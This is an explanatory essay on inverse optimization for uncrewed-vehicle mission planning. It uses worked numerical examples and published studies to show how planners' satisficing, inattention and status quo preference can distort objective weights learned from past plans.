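# When weights learned from planners' past choices record habits and biases instead of intent

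## How objective weights are learned from past plans

Objective weights are numbers that set how much each goal counts when planning software compares plans. For a team of uncrewed vehicles (aircraft, ground robots or boats), typical goals are to finish quickly, use little fuel and lose few vehicles, and one plan is rarely best on all of them. Designers can set the weights by hand or estimate them from plans that people made earlier. The estimate usually assumes that each person chose the best plan available by their own standards. People who plan in a hurry or by habit often don't do this, and the estimated weights then reflect their shortcuts as if these were what they valued.

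Here, the planner is the person who makes or approves plans, and the solver is the algorithm that computes them. Intent means the trade-offs that the planner, or the commander the planner serves, would endorse with enough time and information.

### The solver and its weighted score

A solver of this kind takes the vehicles, the tasks and the limits on both (battery reserves, top speeds, safe distances) and searches for the assignment with the best score. *Mission Capability-Aware UAV Swarm Coordination for Autonomous Disaster Response* (Shakeel, Mahmood and colleagues, 2026) describes a recent one for search and rescue. A high-altitude platform divides a disaster area into regions, estimates how much rescue capability each region needs, and assigns uncrewed aerial vehicles (UAVs) to them. The score is a weighted sum of seven objectives, including completion time, energy use, coverage of victims,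 loss of communication quality and uneven workload. The seven weights sum to one, and an eighth coefficient penalises regions that receive less capability than they need. No weight can be negative, but the formula does not set their values, and different values can send the same aircraft to different places.

Some weights are unavoidable because the objectives conflict. *A revision on Multi-Criteria Decision Making methods for Multi-UAV Mission Planning Support* (Ramirez-Atencia, Rodriguez-Fernandez and Camacho, 2024) starts from a solver that returns every plan it finds that no other plan beats on all criteria at once. There can be hundreds of these plans. A filter that keeps only the most significant compromises cuts the list to tens, but the operator still has to pick one. Operators could settle the choice by stating their preferences beforehand, but most of the time they do not. Once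 someone supplies weights, the simplest ranking method the paper compares is the weighted sum, which divides each plan's value on each criterion by the largest value among the candidates, multiplies the result by that criterion's weight, and adds up the products for each plan.

An organisation that has planned missions for years may be able to learn these weights from its plan log, the record of situations, available options and chosen plans. The reason for using the log is that experienced people make good trade-offs they cannot easily write down. Bärmann, Martin and colleagues (2020), in *An Online-Learning Approach to Inverse Optimization*, point to human operators who have tuned their own objectives over many years, and whose judgement an organisation may want to copy into decision software or run in large simulations. In manufacturing, Dixit, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering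 expert objectives in production planning via inverse optimization*, learned weights from past production plans at the chemical company Dow. In robotics, Shi and Sukhatme (2024), in *Inverse Risk-sensitive Multi-Robot Task Allocation*, note that domain experts normally fix the parameters before the robots go out. The supervisor who later watches the team may not know how to alter an optimization problem, but can suggest a different allocation. If software could infer the parameters from that suggestion, nobody would need to stop the mission and redesign the problem.

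### Inverse optimization and the premise it rests on

Working backwards from plans to weights is called inverse optimization. The survey *Inverse Optimization* (Chan, Mahmood and Zhu, 2021) defines it by contrast with the ordinary, or forward, problem, which starts from an objective and a set of constraints and finds a best decision. The inverse problem starts from decisions and finds an objective, or constraints, under which those decisions are exactly or nearly optimal. The vehicle team usually knows the constraints and needs to find the weights. There are usually many sets of weights that fit the observed plan perfectly, meaning that the plan is the best feasible one under each set.

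With a long log, often no single set of weights fits every plan, so the analyst needs a measure of how badly a given set fits. A common one is the suboptimality loss, which Mohajerin Esfahani, Shafieezadeh-Abadeh and colleagues (2015) introduced in *Data-driven Inverse Optimization with Imperfect Information*. Where lower scores are better, it is

$$\ell_w(s,x) = F_w(s,x) - \min_{y \in X(s)} F_w(s,y)$$

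Here *s* is the situation, *x* the plan that the planner chose, *X(s)* the set of feasible plans in that situation, and *F* the score of a plan under the proposed weights *w*. The loss is the gap between the score of the chosen plan and the score of the best feasible plan. It is zero exactly when the chosen plan is optimal under the proposed weights, and positive otherwise. The analyst adds up the loss over the whole log and looks for the weights that minimize the total.

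The suboptimality loss is attractive partly because it is easier to minimize. Measuring how far the chosen plan lies from the plan that the weights predict would be closer to what most users care about, but Mohajerin Esfahani and colleagues point out that this makes the fitting problem intractable in general, even when the planner's own problem is easy. When the score is a weighted sum, the total suboptimality loss is a convex function of the weights, so a search that keeps reducing the loss ends at a global minimum. However, if all the weights are zero, every plan scores the same, so every choice is optimal and the loss is zero. *Learning in Inverse Optimization* (Zattoni Scroccaro, Atasoy and Mohajerin Esfahani, 2023) therefore excludes that solution by fixing the overall size of the weights. This rules out no other ranking of plans, since multiplying every weight by the same positive number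 leaves the ranking unchanged.

Weights that explain a planner's choices can be taken as the planner's own only under the optimality assumption, which is that the planner chose the best feasible plan by the planner's own objectives, apart from random error. Bärmann and colleagues show that if every recorded decision was optimal under the true objective, then that objective has a total loss of exactly zero, and no candidate can do better. If some decisions were not optimal, this guarantee no longer holds, and other weights may well have a lower loss than the true ones.

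Researchers in the field accept that records are imperfect. Chan and colleagues list noisy measurements, inconsistent behaviour and unobserved context among the reasons why no weights fit a whole data set. Mohajerin Esfahani and colleagues add bounded rationality, which means that people settle for less than the best because their time or ability to calculate is limited, and they treat imperfect information as normal. The difficulty is that "error" can mean either random or systematic error. Random errors, such as misreading a figure or clicking on the wrong line, fall in both directions over many plans. Systematic error recurs in the same direction under the same conditions, as when a busy planner always leans towards the faster plan.

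More data reduces only random error. Ahmadi, Ganjkhanloo and Ghobadi (2026), in *Pooled Inverse Optimization*, study a single decision observed many times with noise. They prove that the expected error in the estimated decision is at most 2σ/√K, where K is the number of observations and σ measures the size of the noise. A hundred times as many observations cut that bound to a tenth. But the bound applies to noise that scatters around the true decision. If a habit has shifted the observations away from the true decision, collecting more of them gives a more precise estimate of the shifted decision.

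### Three plans and one weight

Suppose, for example, that a planner has three plans for the same mission. Each plan's score is its duration in minutes plus *w* times its expected loss as a percentage of the vehicles, and lower is better. Fixing the weight on minutes at 1 rules out the all-zero solution and leaves *w*, in minutes per percentage point, as the only number to learn. Let the intended value of *w* be 2, meaning that the planner, on reflection, would accept two extra minutes to reduce the expected loss by one percentage point.

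| Plan | Minutes | Expected loss | Score at w = 2 | Score at w = 5/3 | Best when |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 10% | 60 | 56.7 | w is at most 5/3 |
| B | 50 | 4% | 58 | 56.7 | w is from 5/3 to 20/3 |
| C | 70 | 1% | 72 | 71.7 | w is at least 20/3 |

Plan B is best at the intended weight. The ranges in the last column come from comparing the plans in pairs. A scores no worse than B when 40 + 10w ≤ 50 + 4w, or w ≤ 5/3. B scores no worse than C when 50 + 4w ≤ 70 + w, or w ≤ 20/3. So under the optimality assumption, choosing A implies a weight of 5/3 or less, choosing B implies a weight between 5/3 and 20/3, and choosing C implies a weight of 20/3 or more.

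Even a flawless planner's choices do not determine the weight exactly. If a planner picks B every time, the weight could lie anywhere in a range whose top is four times its bottom, and more choices of B would not narrow it. Ahmadi and colleagues prove that in linear problems, when a best decision is unique, a whole cone of objectives makes it best, and repeated observations of the same decision cannot shrink that cone. Only different situations, with different options, can do so. What a choice implies also depends on which options the log lists. If the log had listed only A and C, a choice of A would imply only that w ≤ 10/3, which the intended weight of 2 satisfies.

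Now suppose a log covers 100 missions. On 70 of them, the planner has time to compare the plans and chooses B. On the other 30, the planner is busy, sees that A is quick and acceptable, and approves it. The planner's intent is the same in all 100 missions. Under the intended weight, each choice of A has a loss of 60 − 58 = 2 minutes, so the total loss for the log is 60 minutes. Under w = 5/3, A and B tie at 56.7, so every choice in the log is optimal and the total loss is zero.

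No other weight achieves this, because 5/3 is the only number in both A's and B's ranges. The fit therefore returns 5/3 and scores the planner's real intent as a worse explanation of the planner's choices. *Outperformance Inverse Optimization* (Kitaoka, 2026) calls the results of fitting imperfect choices in this way "compromise weights". The weight 5/3 matches neither the considered choices, which fit 2 perfectly well, nor anything the planner would endorse.

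The mixture of 70 and 30 does not affect the result. A single shortcut among 10,000 considered choices also gives a best fit of exactly 5/3, because one choice of A excludes every value above that. The analyst has no reason to be suspicious, since a wrong model usually fits poorly and this one fits perfectly.

Suppose the next mission has two options: D, which takes 40 minutes with an expected loss of 10% of the vehicles, and E, which takes 51 minutes with an expected loss of 4%. Under the intended weight, D scores 60 and E scores 59, so the planner, given time, would want E. Under the learned weight, D scores 56.7 and E scores 57.7, so the solver picks D. D is only one minute worse by the intended score, but its expected loss is six percentage points higher, or two and a half times that of E. The solver will repeat this mistake every time a similar pair of options comes up, on quiet days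 as well as busy ones.

The example is contrived in that the learned weight sits exactly on a tie, which a careful analyst might notice with only one weight and three plans. The augmented suboptimality loss of Zattoni Scroccaro and colleagues does react to ties, because it penalises the chosen plan unless it beats each alternative by a margin. With a margin of one minute, the loss at w = 5/3 is one minute per mission instead of zero, and minimising it over the same log raises the estimate to 11/6, or about 1.83. This is an improvement, but it is still below 2, and 11/6 is the weight at which D and E tie. The margin protects the estimate against small disturbances in the data but doesn't help determine whether the planner meant to choose A.

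Real logs are more varied, so shortcuts can conflict with considered choices and worsen the fit, but the estimated weight can still be wrong. Suppose the log also includes a few missions on which the planner had time and chose E over D. Those choices imply a weight of at least 11/6, while the choices of A imply at most 5/3, so no weight satisfies both and the loss is positive. The best fit is still 5/3 if the log has more choices of A than of E, and 11/6 if it has fewer. Both estimates are below the intent, and the analyst sees only a small residual that looks the same as one left by ordinary carelessness.

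A planner who is careless but has no habit might choose B 90 times and slip to A five times and to C five times. No weight makes both A and C optimal, and the smallest total loss for these 100 missions is 75 minutes, close to the 80 minutes under the intended weight. Harmless random slips therefore give a noticeably worse fit than 30 shortcuts in the same direction. The best weight for this log is again 5/3, even though the slips are evenly balanced, because the loss from a choice of A rises twice as steeply with *w* as the loss from a choice of C falls. Chan and colleagues note that fitting by suboptimality lacks the statistical guarantees of some slower methods. The size of the loss measures how far the choices contradict one another under the model, and is a poor guide to whether they express what the planner wanted.

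### Where a habit ends up in the model

When planners consistently depart from their own best plan, the departure must affect some of the fitted model's parameters. It can change an existing weight, be captured by a new term that describes the habit, or be counted as noise.

In the log of 100 missions, haste distorts a weight the model already has, its one free number *w*, and so looks like a lower concern for losses. Letting the weight vary from person to person does not remove the problem. In *Inverse Multiobjective Optimization Through Online Learning*, Dong and Zeng (2020) observe that most work treats inconsistent choices as measurement error or suboptimal decisions. They suggest instead that people weigh the same criteria differently. Sometimes people surely do, but on this reading a busy planner would also seem to care less about losses than an unhurried one with identical intent.

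Adding a term to the objective can keep the habit out of *w* if the log holds the right information. Suppose the log records which plan stood first on the planner's screen, and the planner always took that plan, whether it was A or B. Add a penalty of *h* minutes to every plan that did not stand first. With w = 2 and *h* at 2 or more, A is now best on the hurried days (60 against 58 + h) and B on the others, so the intended weight fits the log with no loss. But w = 5/3 with no penalty fits equally well, so the analyst needs some further reason to prefer the first account. The designers also have to remove the penalty before the solver makes its own plans, so that it picks E over D, as the planner would wish. Otherwise, the order of a list becomes part of a military or humanitarian objective.

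The name of the new term can also mislead. When a supervisor suggests a different allocation, Shi and Sukhatme explain the whole difference with a model of how the supervisor perceives risk. The model replaces the stated probability *p* that a robot stays intact with a perceived one, exp(−β(−log p)^α). The two are equal when α and β are both 1, while lowering β to 0.5 turns a stated 81% into a perceived 90%. The method then looks for the smallest change in α, β and a safety threshold that would have made the allocation algorithm produce the supervisor's suggestion. In the motivating case, which is sensible, a supervisor sees several rounds without damage, comes to think the robots are safer than the formula implies, and proposes a smaller, cheaper robot. Shi and Sukhatme allow that a supervisor may depart from the algorithm because of better understanding or personal preference, but the method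 adjusts the same three parameters in either case. If a supervisor picked the smaller robot because it had always been given that job, the software would still change its estimate of how that person perceives risk.

The remaining option is to treat the shortcuts as noise. Mohajerin Esfahani and colleagues provide for this with a bounded rationality loss, which gives no penalty to a choice within a set tolerance of the best. In the example, a tolerance of two minutes is just large enough for A to incur no penalty at the intended weight. But with that tolerance, every weight from 4/3 to 2 fits the log perfectly. The intended value is at the edge of that range, and an analyst who takes the midpoint gets 5/3 again. Treating the shortcuts as noise also discards the most informative facts about them, which are that they all favour speed and all happen on busy days.

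A planner's habit affects the solver differently depending on where it ends up in the fitted model. If it is in a weight, it changes every future plan. If it is in a separate term, it changes future plans only if the designers keep that term. If it is in the noise estimate, it may do little harm to the plans, provided the weights have not also shifted. The total loss can be the same in all three cases.

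### Why simulated planners cannot expose the problem

Developers of these methods often don't know a planner's true weights, so they check their methods with recovery tests. They choose some weights, generate plans from them, and check whether the learning method recovers the weights from the plans. In *Inferring Implicit Trait Preferences for Task Allocation in Heterogeneous Teams*, Mallampati and Ravichandar (2023) ran such a test for robot task allocation. Their weights reflect how much each trait, meaning a capability such as speed, matters to each task. They learn the weights instead of asking for them because, they argue, people find it hard to state such trade-offs but are good at solving problems that involve them.

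Their method does not minimise a suboptimality loss. It looks at consistency. If an expert gives a task nearly the same total amount of some trait in every demonstration, the method infers that the trait matters to that task. To allow for teams in which all the robots are alike, so that consistency is inevitable, it also measures how much the trait varied among the robots on offer. The weight is

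$$\hat{W} = \frac{CV_{div}}{2}\cos(2\,CV_{obs} + 0.5) + 0.5$$

where CV stands for the coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the mean), *obs* for the amounts that the expert assigned, and *div* for the robots on offer. When the robots do not differ at all, the weight is 0.5, which stands for "inconclusive". When they differ a lot (a coefficient of 1), a trait that the expert assigned in perfectly constant amounts gets about 0.94, and one whose amounts varied just as widely gets about 0.10.

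Mallampati and Ravichandar tested the method on three tasks and three types of robot, with three traits and 15 robots of each type. They set the true weights by hand in several patterns, ranging from one in which a single trait mattered to one in which all three did, with weights closer together (0.5, 0.3 and 0.2). A program then solved the allocation problem under those weights to produce 1,000 demonstrations. The method recovered the order of the weights every time from these, and in 81.3% of cases when it had only 100 demonstrations.

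This is decent evidence that the method can reverse the calculation that produced the data, but it cannot be evidence about human planners. The simulated expert was itself a solver, unaffected by haste or custom, and it always returned the allocation that minimised the score. Mallampati and Ravichandar state as a key assumption that all the demonstrations are optimal. The recovery test makes this assumption true by construction, so it cannot reveal a problem with it. In the three-plan example, the simulated planner with w = 2 would choose B every time, and the log that causes the failure would never arise.

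There are two further reasons for caution about this test. First, it scores the order of the weights, not their values. In the example, 5/3 and 2 both exceed the weight of 1 on minutes, so a method that returned 5/3 would pass and then pick D. Second, the method relies on consistency in planners' choices, which habits often produce. A planner who always sends two fast vehicles to a certain task because the unit has always done so is very consistent. The correction for diversity covers planners who had no alternative, but not those who had alternatives and never looked at them.

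Testing on real data does not by itself show whether inferred weights are correct. Mallampati and Ravichandar also applied their method to a public data set of about 3,600 players from the video game FIFA 20, each with 37 traits, treating players as the agents and playing positions as the tasks. The true weights are unknown for this data, so they could not check the inferred ones. Instead, they measured how often the resulting allocation put players in the positions listed in the data set. By that measure, a method does well when it reproduces the record, including any habits the record contains.

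A recovery test could detect this error if the simulated planner also took shortcuts. The experimenter would give the planner a weight of 2 but have it take A on 30 missions out of 100 anyway. Fitting the log would give 5/3, and the experimenter would see the error because the true weight is known. Doing this for a real planning cell would first require knowing which shortcuts its planners take, and when.

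## Accepting the first good-enough plan under workload

In the log of 100 missions, the planner approved plan A on busy days because it was quick and acceptable. Economists and psychologists call this satisficing, which means taking the first acceptable option instead of searching for the best. The idea comes from the social scientist Herbert Simon. In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), he saw no evidence that people facing a choice of any complexity do the calculations that optimal choice requires, and he proposed a procedure they could manage.

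The chooser examines options one after another and stops at the first satisfactory one, meaning the first to meet a set standard, or "aspiration level". A person selling a house might set it at $15,000. When an outcome has several components, as a mission plan does, an option must reach a separate minimum for each. Sometimes circumstances determine the order of search, as when offers for a house arrive day by day, but Simon admitted that in other cases no theory predicts it. He also expected the standard to drift up when satisfactory options are easy to find and down when they are hard to find.

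### One standard and two search orders

Suppose the planner accepts any plan that takes under 60 minutes and has an expected loss under 12%. Plans A (40 minutes, 10%) and B (50 minutes, 4%) both pass, while C (70 minutes, 1%) takes too long. If the software lists the quickest plan first, the planner opens A, approves it and never opens B. Under the optimality assumption, that choice implies that the weight on losses, *w*, is at most 5/3. If the software lists the safest plan first, the planner opens C, rejects it and takes B, which implies that *w* is at least 5/3. The planner appears to care more about losses in the second case, although only the order of the list has changed.

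A looser time limit makes the swing larger. With 75 minutes instead of 60, C is acceptable too, so the planner takes A from one list and C from the other. The implied weight is then either at most 5/3 or at least 20/3, four times as much. The planner doesn't approve B, the best plan at the intended weight of 2, from either list.

If the list always starts with the quickest plan, the log may contain nothing but A, and every weight from zero to 5/3 fits it. A weight of zero would mean that the planner does not care about losses, yet this planner would have refused any plan with an expected loss of 12% or more, a cutoff that a weighted sum cannot express. If the list also includes a plan F that takes 33 minutes with an expected loss of 13%, a planner who meets F first rejects it and moves on to A. Preferring A to F implies a weight of at least 7/3, while preferring A to B implies at most 5/3,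 so no single weight explains choosing A over both.

Simon wrote that people do not in general have a set of weights for comparing the components of a payoff. This is a difficulty for inverse optimization, which tries to find such weights. The planner may still have an intended trade-off between minutes and losses, but did not use it to choose A.

*Satisficing and Stochastic Choice* (Aguiar, Boccardi and Dean, 2015) gives a general model of a satisficer with a fixed utility for each option, a threshold, and a search order that varies at random. Differences in utility above the threshold don't affect the choice. In one example, options *a* and *b* are both good enough and *c* is not. The satisficer comes across *a* before *b* with probability 3/8, and so chooses *a* three times in eight and *b* five times in eight, whichever has the higher utility. An analyst who took these frequencies as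 a measure of preference would conclude that *b* was better, even though they reflect only how often *b* came up before *a*.

Aguiar and colleagues also prove that if the search order can vary freely from one set of options to the next, satisficing is compatible with any pattern of choices. A plan log is therefore much more useful if it records which plans the planner opened and in what order. Dean (2017) gives a simple check in *Testing the Satisficing Model Using Web Browsing Data*: a satisficer who has not looked at every option should choose the last one examined. In marketing research, *A Satisficing Choice Model* similarly uses an experiment that collects data on both search and choice, and models the two together.

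### Evidence that people stop early

In most real decisions, nobody can say for certain which option was best. Caplin, Dean and Martin (2011), in *Search and Satisficing*, avoided this problem by having New York University students choose among sums of money written as additions and subtractions in words. Each student saw 10, 20 or 40 sums at a time and could keep the one they chose. In the first experiment, 22 students with no time limit missed the largest sum in 38% of rounds and gave up 17% of the available money on average. When there were 40 options with seven operations each, they missed it 65% of the time.

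To find out why, Caplin and colleagues ran a second experiment with 76 students who could change their selection whenever they liked. The computer paid out the student's selection at a random moment, so it made sense to keep the best sum found so far selected. Most students worked through the sums one at a time and stopped when they found one that reached a certain value. A fixed threshold for each type of round accounted for about 86% of the decisions to stop or continue when the sums were short, and 78% when they were long. With ten options, the estimated threshold was $9.54 for short sums and $6.36 for long ones. The students settled for less money when the arithmetic was harder, even though they valued each dollar just as much.

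Screen layout mattered too. About half the students (53%) searched from top to bottom, and they did worse when the best sum was near the bottom. The undergraduates were doing arithmetic for small stakes, so the size of the effect may not carry over to mission planning, but they also had far less to keep track of than someone supervising several aircraft.

### Four aircraft and thirteen surprises

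Cummings and Mitchell studied that more demanding situation in *Operator Scheduling Strategies in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*. They recruited 12 people with experience of UAVs, the military or flying, and trained each for 90 to 120 minutes. Each participant then supervised four simulated aircraft on a mission against enemy air defences. The targets and routes were scheduled in advance. Participants had to monitor progress, revise the plan when something unexpected happened and, with some versions of the software, arm and fire the weapons.

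Each participant did two 30-minute sessions at about four times real speed. One session had seven unexpected events, such as new threats, new targets, changed orders and system failures. The harder session had 13, which came in groups of two or three within a minute. Cummings and Mitchell also tested four versions of the decision support, with three participants using each: a table of times, a graphical timeline, a timeline that highlighted future bottlenecks and suggested changes, and a timeline whose software armed and fired automatically unless the operator objected.

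In the easier session, the operators coped well with all four versions. Performance was clearly worse with 13 events (p = 0.001), and some operators became overloaded only at that level. Some of these operators began to supervise fewer aircraft and ignored one or more entirely, while the rest tried to manage all four and missed most of their deadlines. Cummings and Mitchell illustrate each pattern with one operator. The operator who concentrated on two aircraft at a time missed three targets and let one aircraft stray slightly into a dangerous area. The one who tried to control all four left an aircraft circling a target for nearly five minutes, missed six targets and sent an aircraft through a threat area, before giving up on two aircraft and sending them home.

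Each target had a strike window agreed with other forces, and operators could also request a later one, either because an aircraft would be late or to spread out their own work. A request made at least 15 minutes ahead was almost certain to succeed, while one made just before the deadline had no chance. Under the heavier workload, operators asked for more delays, and judging when to ask added to their work. The problem was worst with the version that highlighted bottlenecks, which had the lowest scores in the harder session. Its users treated bottlenecks forecast for 10 or 15 minutes ahead as just as likely as those forecast for the next five, and neglected current tasks to keep rearranging later ones.

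With only three people per version, the comparison between versions is weak evidence (p = 0.076 for the overall difference in scores). The effect of workload is much better supported because every participant experienced both levels.

Cummings and Mitchell did not fit objective weights, so the following is an inference about what a fit would return. Suppose an analyst treats the logs as a series of optimal plans, with one weight for each target and one for punctuality, and models the limits of the aircraft but not those of the operator. Under those constraints, the operator who ran two aircraft at a time could have reached some of the missed targets with the other aircraft. Skipping a target that is easy to reach is optimal only if the target is worth very little, so the fit would give those targets weights close to zero. It would also give punctuality a low weight, since the operators kept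 giving up agreed strike times for no benefit that the model includes. For the operator who flew through the threat area, the fit could also imply that the operator cared little about the aircraft.

Different values probably don't explain this behaviour, since all the participants had the same instructions, the prioritised objectives on a screen beside them, and a $50 prize for the best performer. A low weight on the dropped targets could be partly right if the operator had dropped the least important ones. But when one person can handle only two of four targets, even the least important may still have substantial value, which a weight near zero would miss.

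A solver that used these weights would skip targets it had aircraft to reach, and would let strike times slip whenever that saved a little fuel. Delays could be dangerous. Cummings and Mitchell explain that a strike window may be narrow because friendly forces are in the area at all other times. Operators who asked for a delay had to wait for approval, but a solver with a low weight on punctuality would delay strikes without that check.

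### Planning with part of the picture

The operator who ignored two aircraft may have planned well for the other two. That would be limited attention, which is related to satisficing but can occur without it. A satisficer stops comparing plans early, whereas a person with limited attention may look for the best plan but leave out part of the situation. In the three-plan example, a busy planner who never looks at the column of expected losses will choose A because it is the quickest. The log entry is the same as the satisficer's, but if both were offered a 30-minute plan with an expected loss of 40%, the satisficer would reject it and the inattentive planner would take it.

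Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning*, tried to infer such gaps in attention from behaviour. Their model assumes that a driver first decides which objects to keep in mind and then plans as if nothing else existed. The probability of keeping in mind a set of objects *C* in situation *s* is

$$P(C \mid s) \propto \exp\big(V(s,\pi_C) - |C| + H_\lambda(s,C)\big)$$

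The first term, *V*, is how well the resulting plan works in the real situation, including the objects the driver left out. The second term subtracts one unit for each object the driver has in mind, to account for the effort of thinking about it. The last term, *H*, is a bias towards or against noticing certain kinds of object. For instance, a driver from a warm region might habitually overlook ice.

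Banerjee and colleagues put a simulated driver with this bias on a small grid with traffic cones, parked cars and ice. The driver earned 100 points for reaching the goal, and lost 10 for hitting a cone and 100 for hitting a parked car. Driving on ice carried no penalty, but a car on it had a 40% chance of slipping sideways. The driver planned as though the ice were absent and had no preference for driving on it.

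They then gave 100 of this driver's trips to standard inverse reinforcement learning, the counterpart of inverse optimization for sequences of actions. It assumes that the person sees the whole situation and acts nearly optimally for an unknown reward. They made the task easier by supplying the true rewards for the goal, the cones and the cars. The method had to estimate only a bonus for driving on ice, the driver's randomness and the driver's impatience. It could therefore explain the trips over the ice only as a taste for ice, impatience or noise.

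Even the best combination fitted badly. The original driver used two ice patches about equally often, but the fitted one used the first and largely avoided the second. It also drove more erratically and sometimes failed to reach the goal. The poor fit is mildly encouraging because it means that inattention can leave traces that no reward explains. Inattention does not always leave such traces, however, since a low weight on losses perfectly fits the log of the inattentive planner who always picks A.

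When Banerjee and colleagues fitted their own model to 1,000 simulated drivers, it recovered the biases about ice and cones well, but the bias about parked cars less well. Overlooking a parked car carries such a large penalty that the first term in the formula usually overrides the bias, which makes the bias hard to infer from behaviour. In a further test with 215 simulated drivers in ten traffic scenes recorded on real roads, about 12 minutes of driving was enough to estimate each driver's biases. All the drivers whose biases they estimated were simulated, so this is a recovery test with the same limits as those for objective weights. The method also estimates attention with the reward already known, whereas anyone learning from a plan log has the harder task of estimating both.

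People also differ in how far ahead they look. A planner who considers only the next task may use up batteries that later tasks need, and fitting weights under the assumption of full foresight would make the planner appear to care little about reserves. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making*, Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2026) built a method in which foresight depends on the situation. It trains several planners that share one reward but add it up over different numbers of steps. A separate component then learns how to mix them in each situation to match what the person did.

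Unlike Banerjee and colleagues, they used data from real people: 52 in a simulated road-crossing task and 47 in a simulated highway-overtaking task. On episodes held out from training, the method predicted 64.7% of actions in the first task and 71.8% in the second, compared with 54.9% and 62.9% for a standard method. Near another vehicle, pedestrians' behaviour fitted shorter foresight while drivers' behaviour fitted longer foresight, so a simple rule that people under pressure look less far ahead would have been wrong for the overtaking task. The estimates for drivers, however, varied a good deal between training runs.

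The new method predicted better, but the rewards it inferred differed only modestly from the standard method's. The two sets of rewards had a correlation of about 0.75 for the pedestrians and 0.86 for the drivers, not far below the correlation between repeated runs of the same method. Short foresight may not have distorted the standard method's rewards much, or the new method may have left most of the distortion in place. Kim and colleagues could not tell which, because they had no true rewards to compare against. Prediction accuracy is a poor guide to whether the inferred rewards are right, since a program that copied people's actions without inferring any rewards predicted those actions better than either method.

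Two sets of values can be highly correlated and still lead to different decisions. In the three-plan example, the plans' scores under the intended and learned weights have a correlation of 0.99, yet the learned weight makes the solver choose the riskier plan on the next mission.

### Whether the shortcut was rational after all

One might object that the busy planner made no mistake. Under the intended weight, B is better than A by two minutes. If the attention needed to find and check B was worth three minutes to the mission, the planner was right to approve A at once. On this view, the optimality assumption holds if the model includes the value of the attention used to find and check plans.

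Caplin and colleagues derive the best stopping rule for a person who pays such a cost. The person should accept the first option worth at least *r*, where

$$\int_r^{\infty} (z-r)\,dF(z) = \frac{\kappa}{q}$$

Here *z* is the value of the next option, *F* describes how likely different values are, κ is the cost of searching for one period, and *q* is the chance that one period is enough to evaluate an option. The left side is the expected improvement from one more option, and the right side is the expected cost of evaluating it. A satisficer with the right threshold therefore behaves optimally.

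It is less clear whether real people set the right threshold. In this model, the best threshold does not depend on the number of options, but the students' thresholds for short sums rose from $9.54 with ten options to $15.54 with 40. In the second experiment, further search became less likely to affect the payment as time passed, so the threshold should have fallen during each round. Caplin and colleagues found no sign that it did. They suggest that the students were using a rule of thumb that works adequately in many settings. Such rules can work very well. Giarlotta and Petralia (2024), in *Simon's bounded rationality*, cite experiments in which poorly informed people came close to the best possible results.

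But even if the planner's threshold was perfect, the solver should not copy it. Suppose that each further plan is equally likely to save anything from 0 to 20 minutes compared with some default. The left side of the equation is then (20 − *r*)²/40. If evaluating a plan takes effort worth 2.5 minutes, the best threshold is 10, so the planner should take the first plan that saves at least ten minutes. If the effort is worth a tenth of a minute, the threshold rises to 18, and as the effort approaches zero, the threshold approaches 20. The value of a minute is the same throughout. The planner's threshold is low because evaluating plans takes attention, which does not limit a solver that can compare thousands of plans in a second.

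The formula used by Banerjee and colleagues has one term for how well a plan works and another for the effort of thinking. An analyst who could estimate both could give the solver only the first. When the model has no term for effort, letting the planner decide some of the same cases again with more time would help to show how far the effort had distorted the weights.

Some of the limits on the planner remain after a solver takes over. If a person still has to approve every weapon release, a plan in which four aircraft reach their targets in the same minute is a bad plan. The designers should give the solver an explicit limit on how many approvals can fall due at once. Low weights on the targets of the third and fourth aircraft would also lighten the operator's load, but the solver would keep giving those targets low priority even when a second operator was available.

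## Keeping the existing plan

Planners usually start with a plan that the previous shift left or the solver suggested, and they decide whether to change it. Status quo preference is a tendency to keep that plan because it is current or suggested. A planner with this tendency may compare every option carefully and still favour the existing plan for a reason unrelated to its duration or expected losses.

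### Students who inherited a portfolio

*Status Quo Bias in Decision Making* (Samuelson and Zeckhauser, 1988) tested whether people tend to keep an option that is already in place. In class, 486 students, mostly first-year MBAs, filled in questionnaires. Each question had a neutral version and several versions in which one option was already in place. In the neutral version of one question, the student had inherited money from a great-uncle and could invest it in a moderate-risk company, a high-risk company, Treasury securities or municipal bonds. In the other versions, the great-uncle had already invested much of the money in one of the four, and students read that taxes and commissions on any change would be insignificant.

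In the neutral version with all four options, 32% of students chose municipal bonds. 47% chose them when the money was already in municipal bonds, and 21% did when it was in something else. Pooling all the questions of this kind, Samuelson and Zeckhauser estimated that an option with a neutral share of *N* gets about 0.17 + 0.83*N* when it is the status quo and 0.83*N* when it is not. By this estimate, if four options are equally attractive, the one already in place gets about 38% of the choices and the others about 21% each.

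The effect reached significance at the 10% level in only 31 of 54 comparisons, and the students made hypothetical choices for no money. Samuelson and Zeckhauser expect it to be stronger in real decisions, where other people know what the decision-maker chose before and people may not notice that there is a decision to make.

Another of their tasks is closer to vehicle planning. Students ran a regional airline and leased aircraft for two successive years, with no cost for changing the lease. In the clearest version, 87% chose a large fleet when the good economic forecast came in the first year, but only 66% did when it came in the second year, after a bad one. The comparison is imperfect because students chose from four fleets in the second year instead of two. Two of the four versions of the task showed no significant effect.

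Most students kept the same fleet size in both years, but Samuelson and Zeckhauser point out that this alone doesn't prove a bias toward the existing choice, since some people may prefer that fleet whatever the forecast. Their evidence for the bias comes from comparing people who faced the same choice from different starting points. A log in which planners nearly always keep the current plan is also ambiguous, because they may prefer that plan on its merits or favor whatever plan is already in place.

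### Other reasons for leaving a plan alone

Changing a plan can disrupt work already under way. Vehicles in flight need new routes, operators have to learn new tasks, and other units may be relying on the old timetable. Keeping a slightly worse plan is the right decision whenever the disruption would outweigh the improvement. Samuelson and Zeckhauser could rule out this reason for keeping an existing choice by writing "no cost" into their questions, but an analyst working from a plan log has no way to rule it out.

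Anchoring is a different effect, in which people change the plan but not by enough. In a further question, students acted as a water commissioner dividing supplies between a town and its farmers during a drought. When the previous commissioner had given the town 100,000 acre-feet, students gave it 153,000 on average. When the previous figure was 300,000, they gave it 200,000. Few copied the old figure, but it influenced their answers. In *When Less is More*, Abaluck and Gruber (2022) found something similar among Oregon school employees choosing health insurance. Those who switched were excessively likely to pick an option close to their current one on the spreadsheet that described the plans, a pattern they call "approximate inertia". A planner who anchors might reassign one vehicle when the situation calls for four. A model with a single fixed penalty for any change would misrepresent that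 planner, because it penalizes a small change as much as a complete one.

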